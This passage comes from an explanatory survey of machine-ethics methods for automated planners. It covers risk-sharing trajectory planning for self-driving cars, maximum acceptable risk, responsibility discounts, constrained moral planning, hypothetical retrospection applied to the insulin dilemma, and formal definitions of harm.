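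Speed is another obstacle. According to the instructions for the published code, TUMFTM's *EthicalTrajectoryPlanning*, running all 2,000 scenarios takes about 48 hours on ten parallel threads with a graphics processor. Geisslinger puts the number of plans at around a million, so each takes roughly 1.7 seconds of processing on one thread, including the time to save logs, and a car would need plans much faster than that. TUM (2023), the university where the team worked, announced that it would test the software on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

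### How much risk is acceptable?

Fairness between road users matters less if the car takes too much risk overall. Geisslinger demonstrates the maximum acceptable risk with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road with heavy oncoming traffic. Without a limit, the planner overtakes because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a limit of 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million, it treats the overtaking paths as invalid and stays behind the scooter, without any rule about overtaking or safe distances. The method only works if the car plans far enough ahead. A car that plans for one second instead of two may start to overtake before it can detect the danger.

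Across the 2,000 scenarios, tighter limits reduced the total harm, up to a point:

| Maximum acceptable risk | Total harm |
|---|---|
| No limit | 15.21 |
| 10⁻³ | 14.13 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 13.32 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 12.00 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12.73 |

When Geisslinger added risk limits to the standard planner, which otherwise ignored risk, the average risk was lowest at a limit of 10⁻⁴ and rose again as the limit became tighter. Geisslinger attributes the rise at 10⁻⁶ to the fixed traffic, in which slowing down or stopping can cause a crash. The best limit cut total harm by 3.21, about ten times the difference between the combined and selfish planners, but barely changed how the harm was divided. A limit can remove the most dangerous paths, but it does not make the planner choose the safest of those that remain.

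*Maximum acceptable risk as criterion for decision making* (2023) compares automated cars with other kinds of transport to look for a suitable risk limit. Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety of human drivers as a starting point, but expect people to demand much more of a machine. The limit is hard to interpret because it applies to a single two-second path. A car that always drove at a limit of 10⁻⁵ would cause a serious injury about every 56 hours, which nobody would accept. The same limit might be reasonable for a rare manoeuvre if the car's risk is far lower the rest of the time. Regulators would therefore need to limit the average risk as well as the risk of each path.

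### Should a person at fault count for less?

The responsibility term multiplies each person's risk by a number r, which is at least 0 and less than 1, and subtracts the result from the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues give three grounds for assigning responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner computes the area a cyclist could legally reach, and if a possible collision lies outside it, the planner assigns the cyclist responsibility for avoiding the collision. The second is driving itself. Drivers always receive a small amount of responsibility because heavy vehicles bring more danger to the road. Third, responsibility can depend on who had room to avoid the crash, so in a rear-end collision it falls on the vehicle behind.

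A discount can change the car's path. Suppose that in the earlier example average risk has five times the weight of inequality, close to the ratio in the survey, and there is no worst-off term. If the cyclist is partly responsible and r is 0.5, the average counts only half of her risk.

| | Path A, close to the cyclist | Path B, further away | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk counts in full | 0.303 | 0.273 | B |
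| Cyclist's risk counts for half | 0.220 | 0.232 | A |

The car now passes closer to her and doubles her risk from 0.05 to 0.10.

The main argument for a discount is fairness to everyone else. If a cyclist rides through a red light, it seems wrong to protect her by swerving towards another cyclist who has waited for green. Geisslinger and colleagues also worry that pedestrians will step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop, and they hope a discount would discourage this. That seems optimistic, because a pedestrian willing to rely on a car's brakes is unlikely to be deterred by a discount in its cost function, and the car would presumably still stop if it could.

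A planner is also poor at judging fault. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge the difference between a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly and one who is running for his life, but software can't reliably tell them apart. It may also fail to recognise that the person is a child. The discount can apply before anyone does anything wrong, because it covers collisions that would happen only if the other person broke a rule. A car might therefore leave less room for a cyclist who has broken no rules, because any swerve into its path would be her fault.

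A more basic problem is that the formula in the 2022 paper averages risk over the road users but doesn't divide the discount by their number. With three road users and r at 0.5, the cyclist's risk of 0.10 contributes 0.033 through the average to the score the planner minimizes, and the discount subtracts 0.05. On these two terms alone, putting her in more danger would lower the score, although the paper says the design prevents this. Geisslinger's dissertation warns that such a term could lead the car to seek out risk for the person at fault, and corrects the formula by dividing the discount by the number of road users too.

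Even after the correction, the discount reduces the weight of a person's risk relative to comfort and travel time, although Geisslinger intends responsibility to matter when the car has to divide risk between people. The car would then give less weight to the risk to a pedestrian who crosses in the wrong place when comparing it with a few seconds of the passengers' time. The argument about the two cyclists doesn't justify this. A fairer version would apply the discount only when protecting the person at fault would put somebody else at risk. Even then, r should probably be small, since a person doesn't deserve a broken leg for a moment's carelessness.

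### Less harm in total, more for cyclists

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, changed the Munich planner's prediction network to give more weight to the most relevant parts of a road user's past movement. They also added a penalty for paths whose total risk exceeds a reference value. They ran the original and modified planners on 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios.

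| | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios completed | 70.70% | 77.95% |
| Total harm | 22.35 | 18.16 |
| Harm to the automated car | 11.50 | 9.86 |
| Harm to others | 10.84 | 8.30 |
| Harm to vulnerable road users | 3.11 | 3.45 |

Total harm fell by 19%, but harm to vulnerable road users rose by 11%, and their share of the total went from 14% to 19%. Wei and Wang suggest that the new cost may have too much weight. That would fit, since the cost depends on the sum of the risks and not on who bears them. But because the researchers changed the predictions at the same time, we can't tell from the results which change reduced total harm or which one raised it for cyclists and pedestrians.

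The reference value is also odd. As printed, it is the total risk divided by the number of entries in the car's own list of risks. If both calculations cover the same road users, the total will exceed the reference whenever the total is above zero and the list has more than one entry, so the new cost would almost always apply. It would then work much like extra weight on the planner's existing average-risk term.

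Li and Okhrin (2025) train a planner by reinforcement learning, in which software improves through trial and error. The planner learns to choose safer targets for the car's motion because it receives a penalty during training that combines collision probability with severity of harm. As in other learned systems, the balance between risk and progress is harder to inspect.

### Risk from the other person's point of view

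When an automated car overtakes in another driver's blind spot, it may have exact positions for both vehicles, while the other driver may not know it is there and could be startled when it cuts in. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* argues that the two therefore face different risks, and that planners should estimate both. It criticises Geisslinger and colleagues for estimating risk only from the automated car's perspective. The criticism is fair about uncertainty, because their planner doesn't account for how well others can predict the car. The paper also says that Geisslinger's group ignores differences in collision severity, which seems mistaken, since their harm formula depends on each party's mass and protection.

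The study's planner can minimise one of three costs. The egoistic cost covers the risk to the automated car, the altruistic cost covers the risk to everyone else, and the collective cost is the average of the two. To calculate the risk to another driver, the planner assumes that the driver expects the car to follow its planned path but is unsure exactly where it will be. No established model can estimate that uncertainty yet, so the researchers set it by hand to low, moderate or high.

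The study used 683 CommonRoad scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 recorded on a US motorway. Each scenario ran seven times, once with the egoistic cost and once at each of three levels of uncertainty with each of the other two costs. In one T-junction scenario, the egoistic car turned left in front of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions waited for it to pass. In a merging scenario, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap when others could predict its movements well, but otherwise slowed down and joined behind the second vehicle.

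Compared with the egoistic car, the collective car faced 7.5% to 8.7% more risk and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It lost very little time, covering about 52 metres on average at the T-junctions, almost the same as the egoistic car. The altruistic car covered 46 to 51 metres and produced the highest overall risk of the three, because it put itself in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective car did.

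The collective cost gives everyone's risk the same weight and has no separate term for equality or the worst-off. In that respect it resembles the average-risk planner that did well in Geisslinger's tests. The collective car's advantage in overall risk is partly built in, because the study scored the planners by the same cost it was minimising. The study measured estimated risk, not injuries in simulated crashes, and again the other vehicles never reacted. A real driver who noticed the car hesitating at a junction might wave it through or brake, and either response would change the risk for both.

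## What should a planner do when outcomes are uncertain and moral theories disagree?

A planner that only minimises average risk, like one of those Geisslinger tested, follows the usual rule for uncertain outcomes and maximises expected utility. It weights each possible outcome by its probability and chooses the policy (its action for each possible state) with the best average. This rule can give troubling answers when the outcomes are very different in kind.

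Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, give the example of a company that can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. Suppose a successful drug has a utility of 1,000,000 and each satisfied customer of the beauty product has a utility of 1. Researching the drug then has an expected utility of 500,000, so by this measure the company should make the beauty product if more than 500,000 people will like it. Giving the drug a higher value only raises the number of customers needed. Many people would say that no number of satisfied customers should outweigh a 50% chance of saving lives.

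Absolute rules avoid such trade-offs, but like Weld and Etzioni's ban on harm, they need a limit on how probable a violation can be. In *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection*, Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2023) warn that if this limit rises with the benefit of the action, the rule could turn into an elaborate form of the utilitarianism it was supposed to replace.

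### Maximising reward within a moral limit

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, keep the task and the ethics separate. Their planner solves this problem:

```
maximise V(π)   subject to ρ(π)
```

Here π is a policy, V(π) is its expected reward for completing the task, and ρ is a moral principle that is either true or false of the whole policy. Svegliato and colleagues argue against combining task goals and moral principles in one reward function, because small changes to the function can have large, unpredictable effects on behaviour. Developers would also have to convert journey times and moral duties into the same unit.

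They offer three kinds of principle, each a simplified version of a moral theory:

- **Forbidden states**, from divine command theory. The policy must have no chance of entering any state on a list.
- **Duties with a tolerance**, from Ross's prima facie duties, which the Andersons also used. Each neglected duty carries a penalty, and the expected total must stay within a limit.
- **Moral examples**, from virtue ethics. In each state, the policy may only take an action that a moral exemplar took there.

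The planner finds the best permitted policy by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a sum within limits. The unknown quantities are how often the policy is expected to take each action in each state, with later actions counting for less. The expected reward and the expected penalty for neglected duties are both weighted sums of these quantities. The program rules out an action in a state by setting its quantity to zero.

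The researchers tested the method on a simulated self-driving car crossing a city. The car could drive at the speed limit or 10 mph above or below it, and each road had heavy pedestrian traffic with probability 0.2. The task reward depends on journey time. The table shows what the researchers call the price of morality, which is how much worse the car does at its task because of the principle. They measured this difference in the state where it was largest, as a percentage of the unrestricted policy's value.

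| Moral principle | Journey 1 | Journey 2 | Journey 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Also drive below it in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties, tolerance of 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties, tolerance of 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Examples of cautious driving | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Examples that also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

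The unrestricted car drives 10 mph over the limit everywhere, even among crowds of pedestrians, so the first row shows only what the car loses by obeying speed limits. The second and fifth rows are identical, although they come from different moral theories, because both lists leave the car with the same best speeds. In this test, what the developers put on the lists mattered more than the theory behind them.

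A planner that maximises speed gains by using up whatever misconduct the tolerance allows. With a tolerance of 9, the car sometimes speeds on the first road of its journey. A developer might intend the tolerance for rare emergencies, but the car will use it to save time on an ordinary trip.

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to program the same moral requirements in two ways. The requirements were that the car drive too fast for the pedestrian traffic at most once per journey on average, and that it never exceed the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. When the experts wrote these requirements as a separate principle, every policy met them and was as fast as they allowed, with exactly one expected violation. When they edited the reward function instead, most of the policies were either too aggressive or needlessly slow. Writing the separate principle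 took 24 minutes on average, compared with 45 for editing the reward function. The study was small, and the "at most once on average" requirement suited the new method because it has the same form as a tolerance.

### When no policy is permitted

A moral principle can rule out every policy a system could follow. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system unrealizable and advise its developers to reconsider it. The developers may then change the model or the ethical settings if that is safe. In a follow-up, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein (2021) describe this result as a benefit because it gives developers a chance to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution at all.

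In one example, two lanes merge into one, and a car with right of way can let another car in or keep going. One principle, based on the Golden Rule, forbids any action that lowers another driver's expected value by more than a tolerance. In a version where some states carry an extra risk of an accident, the principle permits no policy if the tolerance is below 0.5. At 0.5 or above, the car never lets anyone in. Developers who raise the tolerance slightly in response to the warning that no policy is permitted would therefore get the least considerate policy available.

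A utilitarian principle always permits some policy, because at least one action in each state has the highest total value for the other drivers. With a tolerance below 1.8, the car always gives way, and at 3.8 or above, it never does. These results depend on the car's model of how its actions affect other drivers. When the researchers replaced that model with one that treated every effect as equally likely, the car never gave way under either principle, even with a tolerance of zero.

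When a planner finds no permitted policy during development, that is a useful warning, but a car that is already merging has to do something. In that situation, Dennis and colleagues' unmanned aircraft chooses the least serious violation. Svegliato and colleagues' method doesn't rank violations by seriousness.

Moral disagreement makes the problem worse. Svegliato and colleagues suggest that developers could resolve conflicts between stakeholders by requiring the policy to satisfy every stakeholder's principle, but each added principle can only reduce the number of permitted policies. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) describes a related system that checks a vehicle's planned actions against criteria from several stakeholders' perspectives and triggers replanning if the actions fail, which helps only if another path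 meets all the criteria.

### Could anyone fault the decision afterwards?

Philosophers call not knowing which moral theory is right "moral uncertainty". A planner faces a similar problem when the people responsible for it hold different theories. One solution is to give each theory votes, as Ecoffet and Lehman did in 2021. Kolker and colleagues point out that the votes are hard to compare, because a utilitarian theory gives each action a score while a theory of duties usually only permits or forbids it.

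Kolker and colleagues instead use hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. The decision-maker imagines each possible outcome and asks whether someone looking back could fault the decision for more than bad luck, given what was known when it was made.

In Hansson's example, you can have an apple or toss a coin for a free holiday in Hawaii. If you toss the coin and lose, you get nothing, but you can defend your choice because you had a good chance of something far better than an apple. You couldn't defend taking the apple and passing up that chance, so tossing the coin is the better choice. This reasoning doesn't require you to work out how many apples a holiday is worth, as an expected utility calculation would.

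To automate this, Kolker and colleagues compare each outcome of one policy with each outcome of another and ask two questions for every moral theory:

1. Did this outcome violate the theory when the other did not?
2. Was this policy expected to violate the theory more than the other policy was?

An outcome counts against a policy only if two conditions hold. Under utilitarianism, the outcome must have had lower utility than an alternative, and the policy must have had lower expected utility. A policy's non-acceptability is the probability that it leads to an outcome for which someone could fault it. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest non-acceptability, so it can always choose one, even when every policy violates some theory.

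The 2023 version chose between single actions. The 2025 version compares whole policies, which lets it take account of later decisions.

### The lost insulin

The main example in the 2025 paper is a dilemma that Jules Coleman discussed in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992). Hal is diabetic and has lost his insulin through no fault of his own. His neighbour Carla has some, but he doesn't have permission to enter her house and take it. Hal can either take Carla's insulin or wait two hours for his next delivery, with a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour.

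Each death has a utility of −10.

| Policy | Outcome | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | Hal lives | 0.16 | 0 |
| Wait | Hal dies | 0.84 | −10 |
| Take | Both live | 0.60 | 0 |
| Take | Hal dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Take | Carla dies | 0.15 | −10 |
| Take | Both die | 0.10 | −20 |

The probability that Hal dies while waiting is 0.6 for the first hour plus 0.4 × 0.6 for the second, or 0.84. Waiting therefore has an expected utility of −8.4. Taking the insulin has an expected utility of −1.5 − 1.5 − 2 = −5, so a utilitarian planner takes it. A second theory absolutely forbids stealing, so it requires Hal to wait.

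When the two theories have equal rank, a utilitarian can fault Hal's decision to wait if he dies, because taking the insulin had the higher expected utility and could have turned out better, but nobody can fault it if he lives. Waiting therefore scores 0.84. Taking the insulin is stealing whatever happens next, so an opponent of stealing can fault all four outcomes, and that policy scores 1.0. The planner chooses waiting because it has the lower score.

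(The formula printed in the paper counts every objection to an outcome separately, which would give taking a score of 3. The paper's worked example counts each outcome once. Hal waits either way.)

The people responsible for the planner can also rank one theory above the other. If a policy does better under the higher-ranked theory, an objection to it based on the lower-ranked theory then fails.

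| Ranking | Score for waiting | Score for taking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.84 | 1.0 | Wait |
| Utilitarianism first | 0.84 | 0 | Take |
| No stealing first | 0 | 1.0 | Wait |

If utilitarianism ranks above the rule against stealing, the objection to stealing the insulin fails because taking it has the higher expected utility. If the order is reversed, the utilitarian objection to waiting fails.

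### A longer version

Kolker and colleagues tested their algorithm on a more detailed version of the case. The delivery is 200 minutes away, and Hal acts in steps of ten minutes, with a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin. He has to go to Carla's house and search for the insulin, and there is a 0.2 chance that he is caught and forced to wait. He can leave a large sum of money, which has a 0.7 chance of covering the cost of the insulin, or a small sum, which has a 0.1 chance. Carla has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step after she loses her supply.

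The researchers also split utilitarianism into two theories, one concerned only with Hal's welfare and the other only with Carla's.

| Theories and ranking | Choice | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal and Carla equal | Take | 0.109 |
| Hal first | Take | 0 |
| Carla first | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and no stealing equal | Take | 0.237 |

Strict rankings are as rigid here as they were for the hospital robot that had to avoid danger. If Hal's life comes first, any chance of saving it justifies any risk to Carla. If Carla's life comes first, Hal must wait, however small the risk to her.

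Kolker and colleagues suggest that the score of 0.109 comes from outcomes in which Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway. That explanation doesn't fit their second question, because taking the insulin gives Hal his best chance of living, so his death can't count against the policy. The score more likely comes from Carla's death. Her expected utility is −1.10, which gives her a probability of dying of about 0.11 if a death still counts as −10.

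Surprisingly, Hal now tries to take the insulin in the last row, even though the rule against stealing has the same rank as the other theories. This is probably because he seldom succeeds. He has to survive two steps and avoid being caught, which has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.128, and adding the rule raises the score for trying by exactly that amount. Waiting for 200 minutes means almost certain death, so its score is close to 1.

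The algorithm first searches for policies that no other policy beats, meaning that no alternative is better in one respect and at least as good in all others. It then compares the remaining policies using the two questions. On a 2020 MacBook Air, average test times over five runs ranged from 43.6 to 59.2 milliseconds. Adding more theories generally made the tests slower.

Those times are short because the problem has only 286 combinations of state and time. The search still examined 243 of them, or 271 when it also accounted for the cost of actions. The second stage compares the histories of every remaining policy, and a policy can have exponentially many. Kolker and colleagues therefore expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the algorithm for small problems that need closer ethical scrutiny. They may try examining a random sample of histories instead of all of them.

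Some of the tests also gave the planner an ordinary goal and a budget for reaching it. Without a budget, a planner that keeps finding good things to do may never finish its task. Kolker and colleagues give the example of an investment system that donates to charity until its owner is bankrupt. The budget lets the system make some donations and still reach its goal.

### Should Hal wait?

There is a reasonable argument for waiting in the short version of the case. Taking the insulin lowers the expected number of deaths from 0.84 to 0.5, but it gives Carla, who would otherwise be safe, a 25% chance of dying without her consent. Many people think it is wrong to save yourself by putting an unwilling person in mortal danger.

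But the planner waits because taking the insulin is theft, not because of the risk to Carla. That risk appears only in the utilitarian calculation, which favours taking the insulin. Suppose instead that Carla has plenty to spare, that taking some is certain to save Hal, and that waiting kills him with probability 0.999. Taking it still breaks the rule in every outcome and scores 1.0, while waiting scores 0.999, so Hal must still wait, which is very hard to accept.

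An absolute rule therefore has far more influence than "equal rank" suggests. A policy that is certain to break the rule scores 1.0 and loses to any alternative with some chance of an outcome beyond criticism. In the 2023 paper, an automated university library could recommend a book to a student by using other students' loan records without permission. The recommendation would raise the student's chance of passing a test from 0.3 to 0.54. With a rule against misusing data, the library makes no recommendation, because every outcome of recommending the book breaks the rule, while staying silent has a 30% chance of an outcome beyond criticism.

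The trouble arises because non-acceptability measures how often someone could fault a decision but not how serious the fault would be, so a theft counts as much as a death. This also explains the odd result in the longer version, where the theft is acceptable partly because it will probably fail. If Hal could reach the insulin at once with no risk of arrest, every outcome would involve stealing, and the planner would recommend waiting.

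Ranking utilitarianism first would avoid this result, but the rule against stealing would then have no effect whenever theft had even slightly higher expected utility. Changing the rule may be better. In one of the longer tests, Kolker and colleagues allowed stealing if Hal compensated Carla. He left the larger sum, and the score was 0.147. If the short version had the same rule and the same 0.7 chance of covering the cost, taking the insulin would break the rule only 30% of the time. Hal would then take it, because its score of 0.3 would be lower than the 0.84 for waiting.

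That change still leaves out the danger to Carla, whom money can't compensate if she dies. A designer could add a theory concerned only with her welfare, as in the longer version. If all the theories ranked equally, someone could also object to the 25% of outcomes in which she dies. If her death were independent of whether the money covered the cost, and each objection counted separately, taking the insulin would score 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55, and Hal would still take it.

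Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of theories to the stakeholders who must approve a system, such as its owners, regulators or the people it affects. The insulin case shows why stakeholders would need to see the planner's decisions in a range of examples before approving it. Someone who agreed to give two theories equal rank would probably not expect the planner to follow the rule against stealing when a man was almost certain to die.

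## Why are harm and danger hard to specify?

In the insulin case, Kolker and colleagues assigned numbers only to deaths, which are among the easiest harms to describe. Most harm that a car or hospital robot might do is harder to put into a planning model. Better models, sensors and data can reduce some of the difficulties, but others require somebody to make a moral decision.

### What a label leaves out

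Grandi and colleagues' hospital model bans the robot from causing danger, but "dangerous" becomes true only when the robot sounds its horn near the operating theatre. If the robot pulled out a patient's drip as it drove past, the planner would still rate the plan as safe.

The label "dangerous" also merges ideas that safety engineers distinguish. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets out the vocabulary for international safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. In these terms, the horn is a hazard, and the harm is the cut that a startled surgeon might make. Labeling the horn "dangerous" identifies it as a hazard but doesn't indicate how likely the cut is or how deep it would be.

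ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers only harm to people. It sorts injuries into four severity classes, from no injuries to life-threatening or fatal ones. Engineers also estimate how often a dangerous situation will arise and how easily people could still avoid the harm. This kind of analysis is a good way to find missing labels, because engineers ask how each of the machine's functions could hurt someone. It would probably find the drip, though it won't find every danger.

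The standards still contain words that a planner can't use directly. *Ethical Decision-Making for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Poszler, Geisslinger and Lütge, 2024) combines requirements from research, standards, draft regulations and guidelines into a five-step decision model for hazardous situations, and lists the value-laden terms that engineers would have to specify before a vehicle could follow the model. For example, a regulator can require a car to keep risk "acceptable", but engineers have to turn that word into a numerical limit. They can measure how much risk a given limit allows, but choosing the limit requires a judgment about how much risk people ought to accept, which they can't measure.

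### Worse than what?

In the safety standards, an injury is a harm whatever would have happened otherwise. That works for engineers who want to prevent all injuries, but a planner choosing between two crashes must also assess whether its choice would make somebody worse off. Philosophers have struggled to define harm in this sense. One of them, Bradley, called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-defined concepts.

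*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) gives the example of an automated car that detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. It will hit the other car in 8 seconds, but it is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over. It therefore steers into the safety fence without alerting him, and Bob is injured. Hitting the stationary car would have injured him much more severely. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have swerved around the stationary car and escaped unhurt.

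Being unhurt has a utility of 1 for Bob, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the stationary car 0. Whether the car harmed him depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Bob's utility in that case | Effect of hitting the fence |
|---|---|---|
| Before the emergency | 1 | Worse off by 0.5 |
| The car does nothing | 0 | Better off by 0.5 |
| The car alerts Bob, and he avoids the crash | 1 | Worse off by 0.5 |

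Weld and Etzioni's planner used the state before the plan as its baseline. Lindner and colleagues' do-no-harm principle instead compares the outcome with what would happen if actions were left out. Whether it permits the swerve would depend on how the modeller describes Bob's injury. If the model has only the fact "Bob is injured", that fact is true with or without the swerve, so the principle permits the swerve. If "mildly injured" and "severely injured" are separate facts, leaving out the swerve removes the mild injury, so the principle forbids the swerve even though it spared Bob a severe injury.

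### Harm as a cause of a bad outcome

Beckers and colleagues define harm using causation. An action harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome is worse than a default utility, which represents what the person could normally expect.
2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

The default can vary with the setting. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a country where nobody expects a tip.

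To test for causation, Beckers and colleagues change the action while holding some other facts as they were. They show why with a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him, so simply comparing the two outcomes suggests that the heart attack did him no harm. But the cannonball did not kill him. When the test holds that fact fixed and removes the heart attack, Batman lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

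By the same test, the swerve harmed Bob if the default utility is 1. His car did not hit the stationary car, and if we hold that fact fixed and remove the swerve, he is unhurt. Beckers and colleagues add that an action *strictly* harms someone only if the alternative would actually have been no worse. Without the swerve, Bob would actually have hit the stationary car, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. But if alerting Bob counts as an available action and he is right about his driving, the swerve strictly harmed him.

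Bob and the manufacturer therefore disagree about which actions belong in the model. A driving simulator could help establish whether Bob would have avoided the crash, but it is a moral and legal question whether the manufacturer should have given him the chance. Beckers and colleagues intend their definition only as a way to state such disagreements precisely.

### Harm compared with a default action

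Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. They ask how the person would have fared if the machine had taken that action, and average over the possible answers:

```
harm    = average of max(0, U_default − U_actual)
benefit = average of max(0, U_actual − U_default)
```

Here U_actual is the person's utility after the chosen action, and U_default is what it would have been after the default action. Taking the larger of zero and U_default − U_actual stops gains in some cases from cancelling losses in others.

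If the default is that Bob's car does nothing, steering into the fence does no harm and has a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert him and he would certainly have avoided the crash, steering into the fence does 0.5 of harm and has no benefit.

The measure can distinguish choices that look identical in outcome statistics. In Richens and colleagues' main example, half of all patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

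| | Survival rate | Expected benefit | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Treatment 2 kills one in five of the patients who would have recovered on their own, or a tenth of all patients. Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. A planner that evaluates only the final state would rate the two treatments equally, because the same number of patients die under each.

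Richens and colleagues make a planner avoid harm by subtracting the harm, multiplied by a weight λ, from the utility of each outcome. They tested this on a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%. They also proved that, under mild conditions, a planner cannot reliably avoid needless harm by maximizing a score based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes. For any such score, some change in the world could lead the planner to choose a more harmful action with no gain in utility, even after retraining.

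### When the baselines mislead

The default action can never count as harmful, because it is compared with itself. Suppose the default is to alert Bob, but he has only a 30% chance of avoiding the crash and otherwise hits the stationary car. Steering into the fence then has an expected harm of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If λ is 2, steering into the fence scores 0.5 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.20. Alerting Bob scores 0.30, because no harm is subtracted, so the planner alerts him and leaves him with a 70% chance of the worse crash.

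Beckers and colleagues make a related objection. In their example, a doctor follows the guidelines in prescribing a medicine, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The doctor harmed the patient, but by this measure there is no harm if the default is following the guidelines. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking about the drug itself should set the default to no treatment. That default gives the right answer here, but a planner has no way to determine which question people are asking.

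Richens and colleagues have a counterexample to the causal definition too. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier because the officer doesn't try to save him. If the officer had tried, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that the second sniper never fired, a rescue would have succeeded, so under the causal definition the officer harmed the soldier. It seems more accurate to say that the officer could not have helped.

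Having more than two options creates another problem. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, invented three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill:

| Treatment | Results |
|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die within a year, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 are cured with side effects, 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis |
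| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 are cured without side effects, 5/6 develop tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics |

From worst to best, the outcomes are death, extensive resistance, resistance to weak antibiotics, latent infection, a cure with side effects, and a cure without them. At least half of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. But at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than on no treatment. A planner that always switched to an option that helped at least as many patients as it harmed could keep switching forever from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and back to no treatment.

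The circle arises because this comparison counts how many people are worse off but not by how much. Sawant and Stensrud therefore prefer to compare average utilities, which always give a consistent order, though the planner then needs a number for every outcome.

### Ten injuries for one death

If an injury has a utility of −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death. Kolker and colleagues use these figures to show how a single scale conflicts with most people's intuitions. A planner using this scale would let one person die to prevent eleven injuries, and would treat a 10% chance of killing someone as equal to a certain injury. Valuing a life more highly would only raise the number of injuries needed to outweigh it.

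People can agree completely about which outcomes are worse and still disagree about what to do. Sawant and Stensrud scored the tuberculosis outcomes on two scales that rank them in the same order:

| Outcome | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 0 | 0 |
| Extensive drug resistance | 3 | 1 |
| Resistance to weak antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 5 | 8 |
| Cured with side effects | 9 | 9 |
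| Cured without side effects | 10 | 10 |
| *Average with no treatment* | *4.2* | *6.7* |
| *Average with strong antibiotics* | *6.0* | *5.0* |
| *Average with weak antibiotics* | *5.0* | *5.8* |

On scale A, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst, while scale B reverses the order. The scales differ mainly in how badly they rate living with latent tuberculosis compared with a resistant infection. Doctors can improve their estimates of how each infection progresses, but patients may still reasonably disagree about how much risk they would accept to get rid of an infection.

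Designers also have to choose how to combine harm to different people. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) argues that summing everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. For example, one plan might give a single patient a 50% chance of dying, while another gives each of 1,000 patients a 0.05% chance. Both have an expected total of half a death, but many people would object far more to the first. Geisslinger and colleagues' inequality term would penalize the first plan, but someone has to choose that term's weight too.

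### Pain, indignity and delay

Health economists often measure outcomes in quality-adjusted life years, which multiply the length of a person's life by a number for its quality. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year in constant pain might count as 0.6. A planner can use this measure to compare pain with early death, though the 0.6 still has to come from asking people.

It is much less clear how to measure the indignity of having a robot discuss your incontinence in front of a visitor. Ramanayake and Nallur's care robot gives every report of a missed dose the same autonomy score, but one resident might find the report humiliating and another might be grateful for it. There may be no single correct score, in which case more precise measurement wouldn't help.

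Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, doubt that ethical considerations in real situations can be ordered on a single scale. One of their examples is a home-care robot that has to balance its user's privacy against the need for nursing. They are also sceptical of claims that a machine could be "more ethical" than a person, because such claims seem to assume a common scale.

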